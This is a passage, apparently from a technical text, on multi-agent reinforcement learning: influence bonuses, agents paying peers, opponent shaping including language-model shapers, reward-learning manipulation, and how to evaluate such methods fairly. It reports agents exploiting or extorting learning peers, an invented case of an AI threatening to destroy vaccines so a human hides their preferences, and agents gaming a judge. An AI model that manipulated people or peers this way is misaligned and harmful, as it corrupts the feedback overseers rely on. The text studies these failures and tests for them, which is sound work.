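Across six StarCraft maps, teams trained with MAGIC won 86.0% of the time. MAPPO, the same learner without MAGIC's bonus, won 73.3%, and a method that rewards influence one step ahead won 78.1%. Yu and colleagues also tested the parts of MAGIC separately on three of these maps.

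| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| MAPPO without a bonus | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with the gate | 82.5% |
| Three steps ahead, without the gate | 84.4% |
| Three steps ahead, with the gate | 88.8% |

Two thirds of the improvement over MAPPO remained without the gate, so most influence between units on the same side was probably helpful, or at least harmless. The gate mattered more in a hunting game, where removing it lowered the return from 57.6 to 47.3. Looking further ahead helped only up to a point. With ten steps, the model's predictions became so poor that the win rate fell to 68.2%, below MAPPO's.

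The gate depends on the whole team's result at each step rather than on the agent's own action. Suppose robot A blocks robot B, which lowers the team's reward by 1, while robot C makes an unexpected delivery that adds 5. The team's advantage is +4, so the gate opens and A receives a bonus for blocking B. A counterfactual advantage like COMA's would give A's action a negative value. The gate also never turns the bonus into a penalty, and it requires a team reward, so it can't protect a peer with different interests.

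Influence scores are safer as a diagnostic than as a reward. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each trained agent's actions make its teammates more certain of what to do. The agents never train on this score, so they have no incentive to inflate it. A high score doesn't always mean that an agent helped, though, because a teammate can also become more certain of a bad choice.

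### Agents that pay each other

An agent whose peers have other interests can pay them to do what it wants. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, give each agent two networks. One is its ordinary policy. The other, the incentive function, looks at what the peers do and decides how much reward to send each of them. Training has two levels, because the payer's learning problem contains the recipient's:

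1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient adds the payments to its own reward and updates its policy.
2. The agents play again with their new policies.
3. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the environment in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

If $\eta_i$ denotes the parameters of the payer's incentive function and $\hat\psi_j$ the recipient's updated policy parameters, the gradient of the payer's reward is

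$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{\partial \hat\psi_j}{\partial \eta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\psi_j} J_i$$

The first factor measures how the rewards the recipient received changed its policy, and the second measures how that change affects the agent that gave them. An ordinary learner with an extra "give reward" action misses this connection, because the benefit comes only in later episodes, after the recipient has learned.

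In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by rewarding the other for cooperating. Suppose both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If one player gives the other 1.2 for cooperating, the recipient does 0.2 better by cooperating than by defecting, and the giver gains 0.8. Yang and colleagues prove that two agents that reward each other converge to mutual cooperation in a memoryless version of this game, although the proof doesn't subtract the rewards an agent gives from its own total.

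In the Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point of reward, so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. Independent learners ended with a negative total reward. Agents that could reward each other came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a central learner trained on the joint reward.

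### Who pays, and who gets exploited

Agents in these experiments lose almost nothing by rewarding each other. The policy of the agent giving a reward is not penalised at all, and its incentive function, which chooses the reward, is penalised by only 0.001 or 0.0001 per unit given. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't be penalised for rewards it doesn't choose. They also found that a larger penalty on the incentive function could drive rewards to zero before any agent had learned how they were useful.

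When its payments are counted in full, the paying agent can end up worse off than if it had learned independently. In the master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) ran the same method in Cleanup with its default settings. The cleaner ended with about +100 and the payer with about −60, while independent learners got about +5 each. When the payer reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The cleaner could exploit the payer without planning to, because it worked only when well paid and the payer's training barely accounted for the expense.

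A recipient can also collect rewards without doing the work. Late in training, one of the reward-giving agents in Yang and colleagues' Cleanup experiments began to reward a scripted agent that fired its cleaning beam and missed. It had probably lost the ability to distinguish misses from hits because its training partner no longer missed. A recipient that discovered this could free-ride by collecting rewards for a useless action.

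Agents that reward others can also exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired a reward-giving agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the reward-giver learned to defect while the other agent cooperated. A reward of 1.2 would raise the cooperator's payoff from −3 to −1.8, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection. If the rewards then stop, the cooperator gets −3 until it learns to defect again.

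This happened in Chelărescu's version of Escape Room, where leaving through the door earned only 1.1. Independent learners stayed where they were and got 0. With payments, one agent learned to pull the lever and went on pulling it after its peer had stopped paying. Chelărescu measures exploitation as

$$\max\big(0,\; G_{\text{independent}} - G_{\text{with payments}}\big)$$

where both returns belong to the same agent and the second includes the payments it received. An unpaid lever-puller gets −1 instead of 0, so its exploitation is 1. The measure depends heavily on how well independent learners do. In the original game, where the door is worth 10, they both rush to the closed door and lose 1. By this measure, an agent that pulls the lever for nothing is then not exploited at all.

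Chelărescu also gave agents an action that rejects incoming payments. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and both agents ended up staying at the start. Refusal is a poor defence here because payments are never negative, so rejecting one never improves the recipient's immediate reward. The recipient is harmed later, when the payments have stopped and there is nothing to refuse. It needs to stop working when it is no longer paid, but an agent that has almost stopped exploring may take a long time to learn this.

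Payments that benefit both agents can still harm others. For example, sellers could pay each other to keep prices high. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

### Steering a peer that learns

In opponent shaping, an agent can change how a peer learns without giving it rewards. This works because many learners follow a predictable update rule.

Take the same prisoner's dilemma, repeated many times. B cooperates with probability $\theta$ in every round and adjusts $\theta$ by following the gradient of its average payoff. A cooperates with probability $p$ if B cooperated in the previous round, and with probability $q$ if B defected. Over a long game, their average payoffs are

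$$V_B = -2 + 2q + \theta\,\big[2(p-q) - 1\big], \qquad V_A = -2 - q + \theta\,\big[2 - (p-q)\big]$$

B's gradient is the term in square brackets, $2(p-q)-1$. B therefore learns to cooperate whenever $p - q$ is greater than 0.5, and A can choose $p$ and $q$ to meet this condition.

| A's policy | $p$ | $q$ | B's gradient | B learns to | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | −1 | defect | −2 | −2 |
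| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | +1 | cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Extortion | 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | cooperate | −0.6 | −1.8 |

In extortion, A gives B just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps most of the gain. B's learning rule works correctly in all three cases. Its weakness is that it treats A as a fixed part of the environment.

A could learn such a policy with LOLA, a method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It adds a term to A's policy gradient for the effect of A's policy on B's next update:

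$$\psi_A \leftarrow \psi_A + \delta\,\nabla_A V_A + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_B V_A\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_A \nabla_B V_B$$

Here $\delta$ is A's step size and $\eta$ is the step size that A assumes for B. Suppose $p$, $q$ and $\theta$ are all 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.3. The ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both $p$ and $q$, so a plain learner cooperates less in both situations. The extra term is +1.2 for $p$ and −1.2 for $q$, so the totals are +0.7 and −1.7. A therefore learns to reward cooperation and punish defection.

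Two LOLA agents playing together usually learned tit for tat and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for two plain learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent got −1.28 while shaping a plain learner, which got −1.54. The plain learner still did better than it did against another plain learner, where it got −1.99.

The standard version of LOLA requires the peer's policy parameters. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents given these parameters picked up coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the peer's policy from its behaviour, the figure was about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the peer is a plain learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. Two LOLA agents can therefore move away from a stable solution they had already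 reached.

### Language models as shapers

Later methods avoid these requirements by treating the peer's whole learning process as the game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to pairs of 2-billion-parameter language models. The models played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The peer updated its policy after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, so the shaper's return included the effects of its moves on the peer's learning. The shaper's prompt also listed how often each outcome had occurred so far.

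The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and in the stag hunt both do best if they hunt the stag together.

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
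| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The first result is harsher than the extortion in the worked example. The peer could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating for 0.10. In matching pennies, it could have averaged 0 by choosing at random. The shaper cooperated often at first, then at a steady lower rate for a while, and then gradually stopped. The peer seems to have stopped testing the alternative, like the agent that kept pulling the lever without reward. A return below what the agent could guarantee itself, whatever its peers did, is therefore a useful warning sign.

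Shapers exploited their peers whether the peers initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma in each case. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past rounds did not produce the same effect.

Shaping led to cooperation only when the shaper's reward favoured it. In the stag hunt, the same outcome gives both players their highest reward. In the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward so that it was highest for mutual cooperation. The method makes a peer easier to influence but doesn't determine which behaviour the shaper steers it towards.

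All of these results come from one small model that chose between two moves and could not send messages. But they show that an attacker can change what a peer learns through ordinary moves in a game, without planting bad answers in a shared training pool.

### Changing the reward a peer learns

Some agents have no fixed reward and infer what a person wants from that person's behaviour. A peer can change such an agent's goal by manipulating the person. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) analyses this with an invented example.

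Two teams, each with one human and one AI, produce two types of vaccine. A human with preference $\theta$ values $N_1$ vaccines of the first type and $N_2$ of the second at

$$\theta N_1 + (1-\theta) N_2$$

The AIs can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. Each human states which type they prefer, and their AI has to infer $\theta$ from that. The first team's AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human hides their true preference. That human's best response is to give in, so their own AI never learns what they want.

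The proposed remedy is a shared value prior, which makes an AI assume that all humans want similar things. The first AI can then learn something about its own human from the other human's honest answer. In the example, the AI assumes that the two preferences differ by less than 1/18. If the humans name different types, one preference is above 1/2 and the other below, so both lie between 4/9 and 5/9. In that range, 90 vaccines of one type are worth less than $90 \times 5/9 = 50$ to either human, while 50 of each type are worth exactly 50. The AI can reach this conclusion only if the other human answers freely, so it no longer benefits from the threat.

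An agent will manipulate someone if it gains more from controlling that person's action than from seeing what the person would have done. The prior raises the value of seeing, but only while the agent still has something to learn. In a comment on Ward's (2022) informal summary of the paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the remedy is temporary at best, because the agent will start manipulating once it is sure of its reward. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward conceded both points and was unsure whether to endorse the prior, but thought it was the right type of solution. The argument is based only on the vaccine example and was not tested with trained agents.

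Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and chooses that behaviour regardless of what the target wants, then an observer can learn nothing about the target's goals from its behaviour. An observer who tries to infer goals from behaviour but can't rule out manipulation doesn't know whether to trust what it sees.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

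One type of bonus comes with a guarantee that it won't distort the task. In potential-based shaping, a designer assigns a number $\Phi_i(s)$, called a potential, to every state and pays agent $i$ for changes in it:

$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

Suppose B's potential is 0 at the junction and 0.5 in the left aisle, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Driving into the aisle gives B a bonus of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, an early hint that the aisle is promising. Driving back out gives a penalty of 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, so B gains nothing by driving in and out. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi_i(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on anything the agents do.

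*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem for games with any number of players. If every agent's bonus has this form, the bonuses don't change the game's equilibria. Any bonus that depends on states in some other way changes the equilibria of at least one game. Kapoor and colleagues use the theorem to justify a method that splits a team reward received at the end of an episode among agents and time steps. They prove that the method is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore keeps the optimal policies.

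The influence reward does not have this form, because it depends on the agent's action and its peers' current policies, and nothing later cancels it. At a weight of 1, A could get more reward by sending B back and forth four times, at 0.368 each, than by making a delivery, which gives a reward of 1. MAGIC's bonus is never negative, so it can't cancel either. Opponent shaping is also outside the theorem, because it changes which policies the agents learn without adding any reward.

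Designers usually add payments between agents to change the equilibria, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and a payment of more than 1 for cooperating removes it. A bonus that preserved every equilibrium would preserve mutual defection. The theorem is therefore useful when a designer is satisfied with the game and only wants the agents to learn it faster. To get agents out of a social dilemma, the designer has to change the equilibria, or at least which of them the agents reach. There is then no general guarantee that the new outcome will be better.

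## Testing whether learning from others helped

Methods for learning from peers can do harm, so an engineer has to test whether a method helped, first by comparing it with fair alternatives and then by checking whether it created bad incentives.

### What to hold equal

Suppose four warehouse robots train for a million environment steps and update their networks every 20 steps. At each update, an independent robot trains on the 20 records it has just collected. If the robots share everything, each trains on 80. Each robot makes 50,000 updates either way, but the sharing robots process four times as many samples.

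The table shows how the winner can depend on what the engineer holds equal. The scores, in deliveries per episode, are invented.

| Held equal | Independent robots | Sharing robots | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps and updates | 20 | 30 | Sharing |
| The same, and samples per update (20 drawn from all four robots) | 20 | 21 | About equal |
| Samples processed, with independent robots using each record four times | 24 | 30 | Sharing |
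| Samples processed, with independent robots collecting 4 million steps | 34 | 30 | Independent |
| Computing time, slow simulator | 20 | 30 | Sharing |
| Computing time, large networks | 33 | 30 | Independent |

The last two rows depend on how an independent run's time is split between the simulator and updates. If the simulator takes 99% of the time, quadrupling the update time makes the run only 3% longer. If updates take 80%, a sharing run takes 20% + 4 × 80% = 340% as long as an independent run, and the independent robots can use that time to collect 3.4 million steps.

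The engineer should compare the methods using equal amounts of whichever resource is scarce. This is usually environment steps on a real warehouse floor and computing time in a simulator. The second row instead compares the usefulness of a peer's record with that of one of the robot's own. The peer's record is hardly more useful here, so sharing helps mainly by supplying more records.

Sharing everything also takes 12 million transmissions, because each of the 4 million records goes to three peers. Independent robots send nothing, so a comparison can hold the amount of communication equal only if both methods involve sharing.

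Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can differ greatly in computing time. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared 11 algorithms this way in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. On warehouse tasks, a standard actor-critic method took 9 hours on average. EMC, which rewards curiosity, took 19 days and scored lower on all three tasks.

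Some learners also learn more from each step. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recommend giving on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy ones. By that rule, Shared Experience Actor-Critic should have had ten times as many steps in Pursuit as the Q-learners, which is about what it needed to catch up with them.

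*Co-RL* (2026) compares two language models trained together with the same two models trained separately. Each pair could give eight answers per test question, and the pair trained together scored 2.0 to 3.1% higher.

### Which controls to include

A win over independent learners shows that something about the sharing method helped, but not what. Other controls narrow this down.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well as the sharing method |
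|---|---|
| Independent learners | Sharing brought no benefit |
| One policy for all agents, trained on everyone's records | Separate policies added nothing |
| Random sharing of the same number of records | The rule for choosing records added nothing |
| The same number of extra records from the agent's own policy | The extra data did not have to come from peers |

Christianos and colleagues included a control in which all agents share a single policy, partly to test whether sharing helps simply because agents process more data. However, agents in this control not only learn from everyone's records but also have to use the same policy, which could be why they do worse.

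A cleaner control is to give each agent extra data from its own policy. Each agent gets three more copies of the environment, so it collects four times as many records as it normally would. Its peers act in these copies too, but they don't train on what happens there. Sharing randomly chosen records is another control that is easy to add and can be just as informative. Souza and colleagues found that it brought no improvement, so they could attribute the gain from their best method to how it chose records.

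A test of whether learning from others helped should keep everything else the same. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left all the settings of their Q-learners unchanged, so sharing was the only difference from the baseline.

### Speed and final quality

A method can learn faster and still end up worse. Here are two invented learning curves, in deliveries per episode:

| Million steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
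|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 30 | 50 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Independent | 5 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 58 | 66 | 70 | 70 |

The sharing robots reach 50 deliveries after 2 million steps, and the independent robots after about 4.4 million. The area under the curve, which researchers often report as the average score during training, is also higher for sharing, at 55 against 45. But the independent robots have the higher final score, at 70 against 60. This could happen if the shared records made all the robots use the same route and get in each other's way.

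The measures of speed also depend on the engineer's choices. If the engineer sets the score at 65 instead of 50, the sharing robots never reach it. If training continues and the scores stay at their final values, the independent robots also have the higher average from about 16 million steps onward.

Real rankings can change in the same way. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) trained teams of five to play a combat game. Their strongest learner lost to all three hand-written opponents after 40 million training steps, but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million.

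The last measurement is a poor estimate of final quality because scores fluctuate. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the scores of individual deep Q-learning runs typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 measurements. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) averages scores over the last 10% of training, which reduces this noise. Gorsane and colleagues take the best team found during training and test it again in 320 new episodes, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

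### How many training runs

Training can succeed or fail by chance, so researchers repeat it with different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. The sample size is the number of training runs. Testing one trained team in 320 episodes shows how good that team is, but not how reliably the method produces such teams. Four agents that trained together count as one run because they influenced each other.

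Suppose results vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true difference between two methods is $\Delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

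Most studies use far fewer runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing averages over five runs per task made a useless change look beneficial about half the time. In the single-agent tasks of *CRAX* (2026), the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

Pairing runs that start from the same seed can make the comparison more precise if a seed that suits one method tends to suit the other. Suppose the sharing method beats the baseline by 3, 5, −1, 4 and 4 deliveries in five pairs. The average difference is 3, with a standard error of 1.05. With five pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from about 0.1 to 5.9. Sharing probably helped, but the benefit could be tiny.

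An average can also be a score that no run produced. In one cooking task, Papadopoulos and colleagues report a score of 86.67 ± 122.57 for QPLEX, which is exactly the mean and standard deviation of three runs that scored 260, 0 and 0. If those were the scores, QPLEX learned the task in one run and failed in the other two. The paper mentions five seeds and 75% confidence intervals, but several of its figures fit three runs better.

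Gorsane and colleagues recommend doing ten runs per method and combining results across tasks with the interquartile mean. This leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so one extreme run can't dominate the mean. It can also hide a method's occasional complete failures, so an engineer should plot every run as well. If the runs seem to fall into two groups, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) requires testing this statistically before anyone tries to explain it.

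Researchers have been slow to adopt such standards. When Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022, a third gave no measure of uncertainty. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) covered another 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers that stated the number of evaluation runs had dropped from 75% in 2021 to 63%.

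### Choosing tasks and tuning settings

The choice of tasks can change the result of a comparison. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which QMIX beat VDN on 14 StarCraft maps. When they kept only six of the maps, a typical number for a paper, the difference disappeared. An engineer should therefore choose the tasks before seeing any results.

The tasks also have to require the skill being tested. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 common test scenarios in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* and found that only 43% required memory for high returns. In the other scenarios, agents that reacted only to what they currently saw did as well as agents with memory. Those scenarios can't show whether an agent learned to remember what a peer did earlier.

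A fair comparison also gives every method the same opportunity for tuning. *JaxAHT* (2026), which compares methods for cooperating with unfamiliar teammates, allowed each method up to 140 combinations of settings per task and a fixed number of training steps. The researchers chose the best combination using one group of teammates and tested it with another. No method was best on every task, and some older ones did surprisingly well.

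Sharing methods often have additional settings, such as how many records to send, so the same number of trials explores their possible configurations less thoroughly. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows 80 trials for methods with an additional setting and 40 for the others. Another option is to report results for different numbers of trials. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single-agent method had an expected success rate of 65% after one trial, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200.

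The winning settings will look better than they are. If 40 combinations are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 11 points too high on average. The final comparison therefore needs new seeds, which *TANDEM* (2026) sets aside before tuning.

Christianos and colleagues could tune only the independent learners, on the warehouse task, and used the same settings for their own method. If anything, this favoured the baseline.

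### Testing for bad incentives

A method that passes all these comparisons may still have taught agents to idle, exploit each other or game a judge. The next tests use frozen policies, so agents can't adapt during the test. They are listed from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | Failure it reveals | Bad result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the group's result and each agent's | Exploitation and some free-riding | The total rises while one agent does or earns almost nothing | Harm to outsiders, such as buyers |
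| Compare judged reward with true success | Gaming the judge | The judge's score rises but true success does not | Faults that the check of true success doesn't cover |
| Mask one agent's contribution | Idleness | The team does just as well without it | Agents that are useful only as substitutes, or that have made others dependent |
| Remove or replace peers | Reliance on particular partners | Results collapse | Weaknesses that the new partners don't bring out |
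| Train an adversary | Policies that others can exploit | The adversary gains a lot at the agents' expense | Weaknesses that the adversary doesn't find |

*Group and individual results.* The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting more than the team's return. Hawili and colleagues record up to 11,192 measurements per game, including how much a team's healer healed each ally. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, current benchmarks for teams of language models don't measure how well agents collaborate or how errors grow as they pass between agents.

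Park measured how much the judged reward exceeded true success. An engineer should track this gap throughout training and check enough cases to detect it. If 60% of 100 sampled results are correct, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the sample can't reliably reveal a gap of 3 points.

To mask an agent, the engineer replaces its actions or messages with a default and lets the others carry on. Masking agents in pairs as well as individually shows whether two agents can substitute for each other. To check whether the remaining agents depend on the masked one, the engineer can compare them with a team that trained without it.

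Tessera and colleagues offer an easier first check, which needs only recordings. It measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action when the second agent's own past is already taken into account. The measure was higher in a task where a speaker has to guide a listener than in two similar tasks. A value near 0 suggests that the first agent has little influence on the second. A high value doesn't prove influence, because both agents may be responding to the same event.

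Removing the peers shows what an agent can do alone, which is also part of the transmission score. If the task needs several agents, the engineer has to replace the peers with new partners instead. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) trains agents with learned partners and tests them with hand-written ones, including some that contribute very little by themselves.

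An agent may score low only because its new partner is weak, so *JaxAHT* divides the score by the best score that any agent could achieve with that partner. If the team scores 0.20 and the best possible score is 0.25, the agent gets 80%. But researchers usually have to estimate the best possible score by training an agent for that partner. Some of the tested agents beat this estimate, so it can be too low, which makes the percentage too high.

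The result also depends on which partners the engineer picks. In *Assistax* (2025), robots trained with 5 simulated people and were then tested with 625 new ones. Their performance dropped with the new partners, but much less when they had trained with more partners or when the training and test partners were more alike.

The engineer trains a new agent, called an adversary, to do as well as possible against the frozen policies or to make them do as badly as possible. This is an ordinary single-agent problem because the opponents no longer change. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an adversary won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of a program for Liar's Poker, but only 0.25 against later versions. In a two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an adversary eventually beat the policies from every training method tested.

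An adversary that gains nothing may have been trained badly, so an adversary's gain is only a lower limit on what an opponent could achieve. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three adversaries, each with a different method, and reports the largest gain.

In a cooperative task, an adversary trained only to make its partner fail can block a doorway and stop any partner from succeeding, which shows nothing about the partner's policy. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. The adversary trains only for its own reward, alongside a third agent that uses opponent shaping to steer it towards policies that work badly with the tested agent. The rule allows an adversary that always heads for the left aisle, if some partner would work well with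 it, but excludes one that blocks the door. Because the rule excludes deliberate sabotage, an engineer who expects malicious peers also needs to test with an unrestricted adversary.

For pricing algorithms, a small gain for the adversary can be more worrying than a large one. An adversary gains a lot by undercutting a chosen-price learner without memory, because that learner can't retaliate. If the adversary did best by keeping its price high, the frozen seller would probably be punishing price cuts.
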